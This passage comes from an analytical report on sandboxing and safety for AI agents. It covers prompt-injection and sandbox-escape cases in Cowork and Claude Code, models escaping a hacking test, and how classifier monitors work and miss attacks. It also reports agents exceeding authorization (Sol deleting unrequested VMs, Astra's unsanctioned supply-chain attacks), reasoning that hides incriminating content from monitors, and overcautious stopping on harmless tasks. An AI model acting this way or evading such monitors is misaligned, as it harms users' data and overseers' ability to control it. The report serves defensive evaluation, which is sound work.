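Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that accepts only requests with the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers. Anthropic now treats permission to reach a domain as permission to use every function available there. It blames the leak on its custom proxy, but that proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad, so the leak was more a failure of a permitted channel than of the proxy.

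According to OpenAI, models escaped from an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said some safeguards were off during the test and the models got out through a flaw in a package server they were allowed to use.

### A harmful prompt from the user

In an Anthropic exercise, a pasted prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in almost every run. The prompt defeated safeguards that depend on the user's intent and did not exploit a software flaw.

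A model or classifier can detect an ordinary prompt injection by comparing what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. If the freelancer asks for new file names and the agent starts to upload a password file, the two don't match. In the exercise, the request and the action matched because the employee's own request included the instruction to send the credentials. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A permission prompt would have gone to the employee, whom the researcher had already deceived.

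Limits on file access and outbound network traffic would still work because they apply regardless of intent, but they have to be hard for the user to remove. An attacker who can persuade someone to paste a prompt may also persuade them to change a setting.

The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. Employees shared it on Slack to discuss it, and one of them realized that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

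### Which part failed

The table sorts the main failures on the isolated side, along with the Claude Code flaws that took effect before the user's consent.

| Part that failed | Case | What an attacker could reach | Who was at risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel inside the VM, together with configuration | Cowork's escape on the Mac | The Mac user's files | About 500,000 people running local sessions, by the researchers' estimate | No direct fix; Anthropic made cloud sessions the default |
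| Vendor-built service | Armadin's attack on Cowork for Windows | The VM and an unfiltered network connection | People whose PC already ran an attacker's code | Anthropic did not accept it as a security issue |
| Vendor-built startup check | Cowork's altered disk image | The VM and shared folders | Mac users whose computer already ran an attacker's code | Anthropic fixed it in later versions |
| Configuration | Claude Code's project settings | Probably everything in the user's account | People who opened a malicious project | Claude Code now waits for consent |
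| Permitted channel | Cowork's leak through Anthropic's domain | Files in the shared folder | People with a malicious file in that folder | The proxy now accepts only the session's own token |
| User | The pasted prompt | Cloud credentials | One employee, in an exercise | Anthropic recommends file and egress limits |

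## Controlled tests of agents in risky tasks and under attack

Controlled tests can measure how often an agent fails, which incident reports and security advisories don't show. Researchers choose the tasks, run an agent on all of them and count the failures. The resulting failure rate applies only to similar tasks. Researchers usually build a trap into every task, so an agent that fails a third of them may fail far less often in ordinary work. The tests are more useful for comparing models or settings on the same tasks.

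### Traps on the desktop

Many researchers base their tests on OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks that agents carry out in a virtual machine. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this setup to give ten models 492 risky tasks. The danger came from the environment in 254 tasks, such as a phishing site or a fake login page, and from the user's request in the other 238, such as uploading code that contained private keys to a public website. A second AI model judged whether the agent intended to do the risky thing, and fixed rules checked whether it succeeded. On average, the agents intended it in 84.9% of tasks and did it in 59.6%.

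These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the tests used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some failures were just clumsy mistakes, such as clicking an advertisement while aiming for the button that closes it. Yang and colleagues also favored tasks that had often triggered the risk in trial runs, which raised the rate.

Most people who lost files to an agent had asked for something harmless. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested that situation with 45 tasks. Each was based on an OSWorld task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete, with the same instructions and only the computer's setup changed. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds history from other sites that the agent should leave alone. Every task could be completed safely, and Claude did so in 28 of the 45. In the other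 17 (37.8%), it did what the user asked but broke a safety condition. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete files.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then had another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, review each action before it ran. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. The reviewer made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. In a separate test, it had correctly classified 79.9% of 324 single actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. But on actions from the trap tasks, the four reviewers in the study were right only 43% to 57% of the time. Situations that mislead an agent seem to mislead a reviewer too. The 45 tasks are too few to measure the benefit of review precisely.

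*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests much newer models. Each of its 600 tasks contains a danger that no single page reveals. For example, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Each task also has a harmless version, in this case with a cooler tub. The table shows selected results.

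| Agent | Carried out the harm | Finished the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, without reasoning | 91.6% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (1017 build), high effort | 17.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The Claude and GPT models almost never made the harmful booking, but they also failed to make many harmless ones. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort usually ran out of steps, so its low rate of harm is weak evidence of good judgment. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped without confirming in about a fifth of the harmless tasks. A user who has to step in that often may well switch to a less cautious model.

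Zhou and colleagues also found that in at least 81% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the model wrote the conflict down in its reasoning and still confirmed the booking. When the user mentioned the danger in the request, the share of harmful runs for the general-purpose models other than Claude and GPT fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. A sandbox would not have prevented the harm in any of these tasks, because the agent caused it through a website it was supposed to use.

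### How classifier review works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. Anthropic exempts the edits because a programmer can check them in version control, which the freelancer with the invoices doesn't have. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

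The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt. If that check flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision. It compares the action with more than twenty rules against things such as mass deletion, sending data to outside services and switching off logs, then checks whether the user authorized the action.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but withholds the agent's explanations and anything the agent has read. This stops the agent from arguing for a bad action. It also keeps the white text in a supplier's invoice away from the classifier, which can still detect an upload that doesn't match the user's request. But the classifier can't trace where the agent got a detail. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job, for example, it can't determine whether the agent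 looked up the job's number or made it up.

A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### How much the classifier catches

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

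- **Ordinary actions.** It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions.
- **Overeager actions.** These were 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier caught 83% and missed 17%.
- **Invented data leaks.** It missed 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

The first step alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

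The 83% figure is the most relevant to accidents like the deletions of users' files, but also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Codex's Auto-review may have made a similar mistake when it approved the deletion of a half-rewritten project. Anthropic says it has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more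 harm than good. It considers auto mode a large improvement on bypass mode, but arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested a later version by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo shared the attacks that the classifier had missed, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

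On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had missed before but missed about 2% of those it had caught, so the improvement didn't come only from memorizing Apollo's examples. The combined 7% miss rate is probably a little low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. It also isn't a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to get past the classifier. In a study with 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

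Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had chosen their own settings rather than being assigned them, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand.

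### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as sending out private data or making a fraudulent payment.

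| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The choice of model mattered more than the setting. Claude without review resisted more attacks than Sol did with Auto-review. Attacks on Sol succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with Full Access, but the reviewing model may not account for all of the difference, because Full Access also turns off Codex's sandbox.

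The test can't show how much auto mode helped Claude. If three models each faced 720 attacks in bypass mode, an average success rate of 0.09% means two successes in 2,160 attempts. The drop from two successes to none in auto mode could easily be chance.

Anthropic paid for and published the comparison, which is a reason for some caution, but the design has strengths. Both agents used the same browser tools, and Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort. However, those tools lacked the protections in each company's own browser extension, and Sol did worst on browser tasks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The results are therefore better evidence about the models in July than about the products people use now.

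### What zero successes can show

Attacks on a model could sometimes succeed even if all 720 attempts in a test failed. If each attack independently has the same small chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often use the largest p that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no successes as an upper limit, which is roughly 3/n. For 720 attempts on one model, that is about 0.4%, or one attack in 240.

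But the 720 attempts were not independent, because they were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. A model that resists a trick once will probably resist it the next nine times. If the repetitions add no information, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the limit rises to about 4%, so a trick might sometimes work in up to one in 25 scenarios of this kind. The right limit is probably between the two limits, since a model's behavior varies somewhat from run to run.

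Even the wider range covers only attacks similar to the 72. Trajectory Labs optimized those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the newer models faced attacks that nobody had optimized against them. A real attacker could test attacks on the current model and use only the ones that work.

### What developers found before release

OpenAI saw signs of GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive behavior before users did. It published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, on July 9, the day before Shumer posted about his Mac.

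In the most relevant test, OpenAI cut off records of its own staff's coding sessions partway through and had both Sol and the older GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. Another model simulated the computer's responses, so no command could damage anything. A monitor graded the severity of each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or uploading private data to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider plan against the user's interests, and OpenAI had never seen Sol reach it.

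Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used Sol for real work. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible for the increases, particularly at the highest reasoning efforts. In one real case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

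The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI's staff use agents differently from the public, so the company treats the results as a signal about its own use more than a forecast for customers.

A second test measured whether models would overwrite a user's changes to files involved in the task. OpenAI had relied on extra instructions to make earlier models careful, but it trained Sol to be careful without them. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both scored only 0.44 for completing the task correctly while leaving the user's changes alone. OpenAI created the conflicting changes for the test, so the scores don't measure how often Sol overwrites someone's work in ordinary tasks.

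OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the generation after Sol, received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity behavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The share of hidden-instruction attacks that worked also fell, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI ran these attacks with an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

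OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so the number of flags could have fallen partly because misbehavior was harder to detect.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether Astra exceeds its authorization less often than Sol. According to OpenAI figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found more unauthorized attacks by Astra than by Sol in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Evidently, a model can improve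 in one setting and get worse in another. These figures predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which is covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score so far on a prompt injection test by an outside company, Gray Swan. But the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicated that it was aware it was doing something it shouldn't.

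Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The tests covered deliberate misuse, so they don't show whether the model became less reckless with harmless requests.

### Whether better models weaken the case for isolation

Isolation is worth less if the agent rarely does anything that needs containing. In OpenAI's test, the share of injections that succeeded fell about eighteenfold from Sol to Astra. A freelancer who has a good backup and wants sixty invoices renamed may already face less risk from using one of the best models than from many other risks people accept on their computers.

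This argument depends on which model the agent uses. Progress has not been steady, since Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5. Some models that Zhou and colleagues tested were far more dangerous than others released around the same time. Each OpenClaw owner can choose the model, and choosing a cheaper one may undo much of the improvement.

Growing use can also cancel out a lower error rate. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 commands and runs 200 commands a day, it will make one about every 50 days on average. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per command but the owner runs ten agents, each as busy as the first, the mistakes come just as often.

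Ten agents also do ten times the work, which can make up for their small mistakes, so the rate per task is a fair measure of those. But it understates the risk to an archive with no other copy, because each additional task adds to the chance of losing the archive, and the extra work doesn't bring it back.

Each mistake also does more damage when people give agents access to more files and accounts. But a better model helps protect accounts in a way that a sandbox can't.

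Tests are also a poor way to show that a failure is very rare. By the same rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. A user can check much more directly that a container doesn't hold a password file. The container may have a flaw, as Cowork's virtual machine did, but then a disaster requires both the model and the container to fail. Better models may also make isolation more reliable, if they are less likely to exploit a gap they find.

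Better models therefore weaken the case for isolation most when the agent works on files the user could easily replace. They weaken it much less when the agent has access to passwords or irreplaceable records, because current tests can't rule out failure rates that would be too high for such data.

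## How much access tasks need, and what isolation costs

Using a better model makes harm from an agent less likely, and isolating the agent limits how far any harm can spread. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends partly on its drawbacks. Most tasks seem to need only a small part of what the user's account can open, and isolation usually adds little to their running time. The bigger drawbacks are that some tasks stop working and that it takes effort to recreate the user's files, programs and logins somewhere else.

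### Access exposed and access used

In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a computer ordinary tasks use. They recorded the files and system calls that an agent and a person each used on the same tasks from OSWorld, the collection of desktop tasks that several of the safety tests build on. An unconfined desktop offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Across tasks such as browsing and coding, both the agent and the person used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

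Limiting an agent to the files its task needs protects the user more than limiting it to the system calls its task needs. An agent can't leak or delete files it has no access to. But nearly every program needs the calls that open, change and delete files, so an agent limited to a quarter of the system calls could still empty a home folder. Blocking the other calls mainly gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

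These counts show what a task used only once it has finished, but a sandbox needs its list of permitted files before the task starts. Huang and colleagues propose recording a person using each application and then letting the agent open only what that session opened. They acknowledge that the recordings are incomplete, since agents also run tools that people rarely touch, such as Python scripts. They exclude tasks that configure the operating system or install software, because these need irregular and sometimes privileged access across the disk.

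OSWorld also doesn't test agents on a machine that holds an owner's fifteen years of documents. If someone asks an agent to find a lost letter on an old laptop, the agent may have to look through every folder and so use nearly all the access it has.

### Copying a live desktop

TClone is meant to give an agent the user's real working environment without letting it damage the original. The agent works in a copy of the running desktop, including open windows and half-finished documents, and the user's version changes only if someone accepts the result.

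To make the copy, TClone briefly freezes the desktop, records which programs are running and which program started which, and rebuilds them in a second container. Both desktops share the same memory at first, because copying all of it would be slow. The kernel makes a private copy of a piece of memory only when one side changes it. TClone treats files in a similar way. The original desktop then resumes while TClone saves a permanent record in the background. The copy has to reconnect to outside servers, because a server can't safely treat two desktops as one client.

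On a desktop PC with 32 GB of memory, TClone took about 10 seconds with 16 copies running at once. CRIU, an existing tool that saves and restores running Linux programs, took more than 50 seconds. The copies needed about 9 GB with TClone and 14 GB with CRIU. Agents using TClone finished whole tasks up to 1.9 times as fast as agents that copied a VM, and up to 1.5 times as fast as those using CRIU.

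Those speedups apply to agents that copy the desktop repeatedly, for example to try several approaches and keep the best. Someone who starts one VM in the morning and uses it all day waits for it to start only once, so the comparison overstates how much time a VM adds in ordinary use.

TClone also requires the user's own desktop to already be running in one of its containers, on Linux with a modified kernel, which rules out the freelancer's Mac. It can discard a bad edit, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the copy's network access or holding such actions for approval.

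### Start-up time and memory

A process sandbox takes almost no time to start. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one for Linux, built on Landlock and seccomp, that added about 5 milliseconds to a simple command. Docker was about 44 times slower, which probably means around a quarter of a second. An agent that started a new Docker container for each of 200 commands would lose less than a minute, and it could avoid most of that by reusing one container. A database ran at nearly full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. The developers ran these tests themselves on one machine, but the differences are large enough that the overall pattern probably holds.

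Stronger isolation can slow individual operations without slowing the whole task much. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that ran in containers with gVisor, software that handles a program's system calls so that fewer reach the host's kernel. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. Users would hardly notice these delays because each call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

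Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) measured how much isolation slows whole tasks. *Airlock* puts OpenClaw in one VM and the software that checks its file and network access in another, so an agent that takes over its own VM still can't change the rules. They ran 12 tasks six times each, with both parts in one VM and then in two. The second VM increased the time spent on local work by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The whole task took only 7% longer, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

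That 7% is the overhead of adding a second VM and doesn't include the overhead of moving from the host into the first. It is also imprecise, since the agent took different steps from run to run, and tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with two VMs. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. If models become faster while local work doesn't, the same overhead will take up a larger share of each task.

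Containers can also start much more slowly than the Docker test suggests. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran Claude Code on 144 coding tasks, each in its own container. The tasks lasted 5 to 11 minutes, and preparing the container and starting the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time. The wait was probably two minutes or more, not counting the download. Most of it came from adjusting file ownership throughout the container's image, the package of software and files from which it starts. The images averaged 3.5 GB, far more than a simple command needs.

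The agent and its container used about 185 MB of memory when idle and sometimes 2 to 4 GB at their peak. Isolation accounts for little of this, because Claude Code itself used most of the idle memory, and the peaks came from jobs such as running a project's tests, which would need memory on the host too. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports much lower memory use for a general-purpose container, about 50 MB idle and 200 MB at peak. It uses a single 1.1 GB image for every task. Most laptops could run that easily. A full VM usually needs more memory, because it runs a second kernel and often reserves its memory in advance.

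### Tasks that fail under restrictions

An agent's speed matters less if it can't finish the task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on the same 89 command-line tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a disk it could change freely. The second took away only the administrator rights. The third also limited the network to 205 domains and made most of the disk read-only. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out when a command failed.

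Every combination finished fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest rules. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. When a command failed, agents usually tried other routes, such as building a missing tool from its source code, and often ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted one task 100 times under the loosest rules and 100 times under the strictest. Its success rate fell from 90% to 29%, and its median cost tripled.

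These results overstate what a person would lose by moving an agent off an everyday computer. An agent there normally runs in an ordinary account without administrator rights, which is closest to the second set of rules. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest rules, average success was 72.5% with administrator rights, 66.9% without them, and 65.1% with the file and network limits as well. About three quarters of the drop came from losing administrator rights, which an agent on an everyday computer often doesn't have. The remaining 1.8 points could be partly chance.

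But a programmer's laptop already has the compilers and other tools that the agents had to install or build, an advantage of the host that this comparison misses. A user could prepare a container with those tools, or tell the agent about its limits. Davidovich and colleagues did neither. They measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how well the restrictions protect the user.

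### What went wrong in practice

Benchmark runs start with a working environment, but real users have to get it working first. Anthropic found that when all of Cowork ran inside its VM, any startup failure made the product unusable, and the agent couldn't explain the problem because it was inside the failed VM. Anthropic has since moved the control loop to the host, so Claude can still answer and help fix the error. Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, because the VM still confines the agent's code.

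Local MCP servers moved out of the VM for other reasons. They were harder to audit inside it, VM updates could break the software they relied on, and some had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database. This was a larger concession, because the VM no longer confines these servers at all.

Start-up failures still happen. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* includes instructions for Windows users whose VM service isn't running, and for those who can't install the VM because they set Windows to save new files on a second drive. A person who chose Cowork because they can't read shell commands may struggle to fix either problem.

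Running sessions in the cloud avoids these faults but limits access to the user's computer. Local files, local MCP servers, the user's own browser and control of the screen are available only while the desktop app is open on that computer. Large files may be slower to work with, and working files that Claude doesn't hand back disappear when the session ends. In the newest version of the app, which combines chat and Cowork, users can no longer run tasks locally.

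A VM also hides the agent's activity from the endpoint detection and response (EDR) software that many companies install to monitor programs on each computer for signs of an attack. With Cowork, EDR software can detect the program running the VM but can't inspect the files and commands inside it. If the agent ran directly on the host, the software could inspect both, although it might have trouble telling the agent's commands from the employee's. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, which help with an investigation but may come too late to stop a theft. Abdollahi and colleagues have the second VM keep a tamper-proof record, which made tasks another 4% slower. This preserves evidence better, but someone still has to monitor the record as it is written.

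For programmers, much of the inconvenience of isolation is repeated setup. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) asked 33 current and former users of sandboxes for coding agents what they found difficult. Eight named networking, eight named setting up their tools, settings and logins again, and seven named sharing files with the host. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, and treats the answers as informal signals.

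Prasakis then checked five VM-based sandboxes for Macs against 23 conveniences, such as keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel, which he wrote, and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. A sixth product wouldn't run on either of his two Macs. Because he chose the tests and built SideKernel, the gap between Docker Sandboxes and the other three is more informative than SideKernel's score.

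Some conveniences weaken the isolation. SideKernel automatically makes any network service the agent starts available on the Mac. This saves the programmer a step, but it would also let a hijacked agent make a malicious service available there.

### The case for running on the host

An agent running directly on the host needs none of this setup. It can use the user's real files, the programs they have paid for and configured, and a browser that is already signed in. Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw around that advantage. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* quotes him describing it as "an AI that actually does things". He has said that other assistants he had seen ran in the cloud and could do only a few things, whereas an agent on your own computer can do everything the computer can, including controlling the lights, the oven and the car.

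His best example is a friend who asked OpenClaw to look through his computer and write an account of his past year. The agent found and used audio recordings that the friend had been making every Sunday. This is a serious objection to least privilege, because finding the recordings was part of what the agent contributed. Someone setting up a sandbox shares the files that seem relevant, and the friend might never have thought to include the recordings.

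Steinberger also had privacy in mind. According to Fortune (2026), his "local-first" design lets people keep an assistant's memories in text files on their own hardware instead of in a company's cloud. They control the stored copy, but an agent that uses an outside model still sends whatever it reads to that model.

Anthropic makes a similar case for coding agents. Claude Code can reach its user's files, shell and network, and Anthropic says that "without this, coding agents have limited usefulness." The code that Claude runs for users of its chat website stays in a temporary container with no access to their files, which Anthropic says keeps the possible damage minimal but also limits what Claude can do. It adds that people give up more by not deploying agents as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. Better models therefore make access more valuable as well as less risky.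 Anthropic has also called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

Developers who use bypass mode also argue that permission prompts add little protection. Granola's *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* describes an engineer who approves one harmless request after another until approval becomes automatic. The engineer then has roughly the protection of bypass mode, "except I have to sit at the keyboard". This is a good reason to distrust prompts, but it applies just as well inside a VM, where bypass mode puts less at risk.

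Steinberger reported in mid-2025 that he had used bypass mode on his regular Mac for two months with no incidents. He also made hourly backups and kept a full copy of the disk, which would have let him recover from most deletions but would not have helped if someone had stolen his keys. His experience shows that an expert can work this way, but two months is too short to establish that it is safe. If each day carries the same independent risk, 60 days without an incident are still compatible with about one every 20 days.

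An empty sandbox is a poor substitute for a computer someone has used for years, as people who favor running agents on the host point out. But some of their examples don't require the user's own computer. United Nations University quotes an early OpenClaw user who was delighted that the agent "does everything a person could do with that Mac mini". Many of those benefits would remain on a spare Mac with its own accounts, though the user would have to buy and maintain it.

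### The figure of 25% more code contributions

Anthropic has published the only prominent figure on the benefit of giving agents more freedom. It says that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". It doesn't say whom it compared them with, over what period, or whether it adjusted for how much they had produced before.

If the comparison was between people who adopted auto mode and people who didn't, the adopters may already have been more productive. Suppose keen users of Claude Code were producing ten PRs a week and everyone else eight. If only the keen users switched to auto mode and it changed nothing, they would still produce 25% more. A count of PRs also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a month's work, and it doesn't show how many passed review.

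Even a real gain of 25% wouldn't measure the value of running on the host, because auto mode replaces permission prompts with a classifier and doesn't give the agent any more files or accounts. A sandbox can also reduce interruptions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. To measure what host access adds, a company could randomly assign programmers to work with or without a sandbox, keep the permission prompts the same, and count the changes that reviewers accept.

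Customer accounts make some benefit plausible. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the earlier default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. At the payroll company Gusto, work across several projects used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders. But Anthropic chose these customers, and an agent can run longer without producing more useful work.

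The same customers are satisfied with auto mode but still don't let an agent freely do everything they can do themselves. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent send emails or Slack messages without his approval. An engineer at Gusto checks every action by hand when he works on live systems.

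### Which tasks lose little and which lose most

For command-line work, much of the loss is predictable before an agent runs. Davidovich and colleagues ran the reference solution for each of the 89 tasks under their strictest rules, and 50 still worked. On those 50 tasks, the rules lowered agents' success rate from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be chance, and costs rose by about 14%.

For another 32 tasks, the reference solution failed but another solution was possible. The overall success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level. Most of the extra failures came from these 32 tasks. In one, every agent installed the statistical software it needed and calculated the right answer, but none made the software available to other programs, which the task also required. The last seven tasks were impossible because the rules forbade something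 each task required.

A user can run a rougher version of this test by asking whether the usual way of doing a job would work with only the shared folders and permitted websites. The table applies this rougher test to other kinds of work. Only the coding rows are based on direct measurements of success.

| Task | What isolation takes away | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rename or summarize files in one folder | Almost nothing, once the user shares the folder | Small |
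| Write and test code with tools already in the container | Little | Small |
| Write code that needs new system software or unlisted websites | Administrator rights and downloads | Large, mostly in cost and failed attempts |
| Work in a Mac or Windows program the user has set up | The program, its license and its settings | Often total in a Linux container or VM, smaller on a spare computer with the program installed |
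| Search or tidy a whole computer | The files the task is about | Total, unless the user shares everything and gives up most of the protection |
| Send email or update online records | Existing sign-ins | Small once the user signs in again, though the agent can then misuse the account |

The freelancer's sixty invoices belong in the first row, because a container can hold everything the agent needs. If half the invoices are attachments in a mailbox, the freelancer can download them first or give the agent access to the mailbox. Downloading them takes a few minutes and keeps the agent out of the rest of the mailbox.

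Isolation is also easier to justify for tasks that repeat. Spending an hour preparing a container isn't worthwhile for renaming sixty files once. If the freelancer does the same job every month, the setup time averages five minutes a month over the first year. Users are therefore most tempted to run an agent directly on the host for one-off tasks, even when it needs very little access.

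## What telemetry shows about users' choices

Telemetry is data that a product sends to its maker about how people use it. It covers far more people than incident reports or laboratory tests do, and it describes their own work on their own computers. However, it records what they clicked but not their reasons. Most published figures on permission prompts come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, so they mainly describe programmers using one company's product.

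### How often users approve

In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude showed them before starting a task.

Between the two reports, the share of permission prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of prompts could also have changed. When someone tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, their later approvals of that command are no longer counted, and neither are most approvals from people who switch to auto mode.

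### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users approve nearly everything when they have stopped reading, but also when they read carefully and nearly every prompt is harmless. Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high suggests that many users click without reading, but the rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. If 3 in every 100 commands deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer refuses those three and approves 97%. Someone who refuses three commands at random also approves 97%, but usually lets all three bad ones through.

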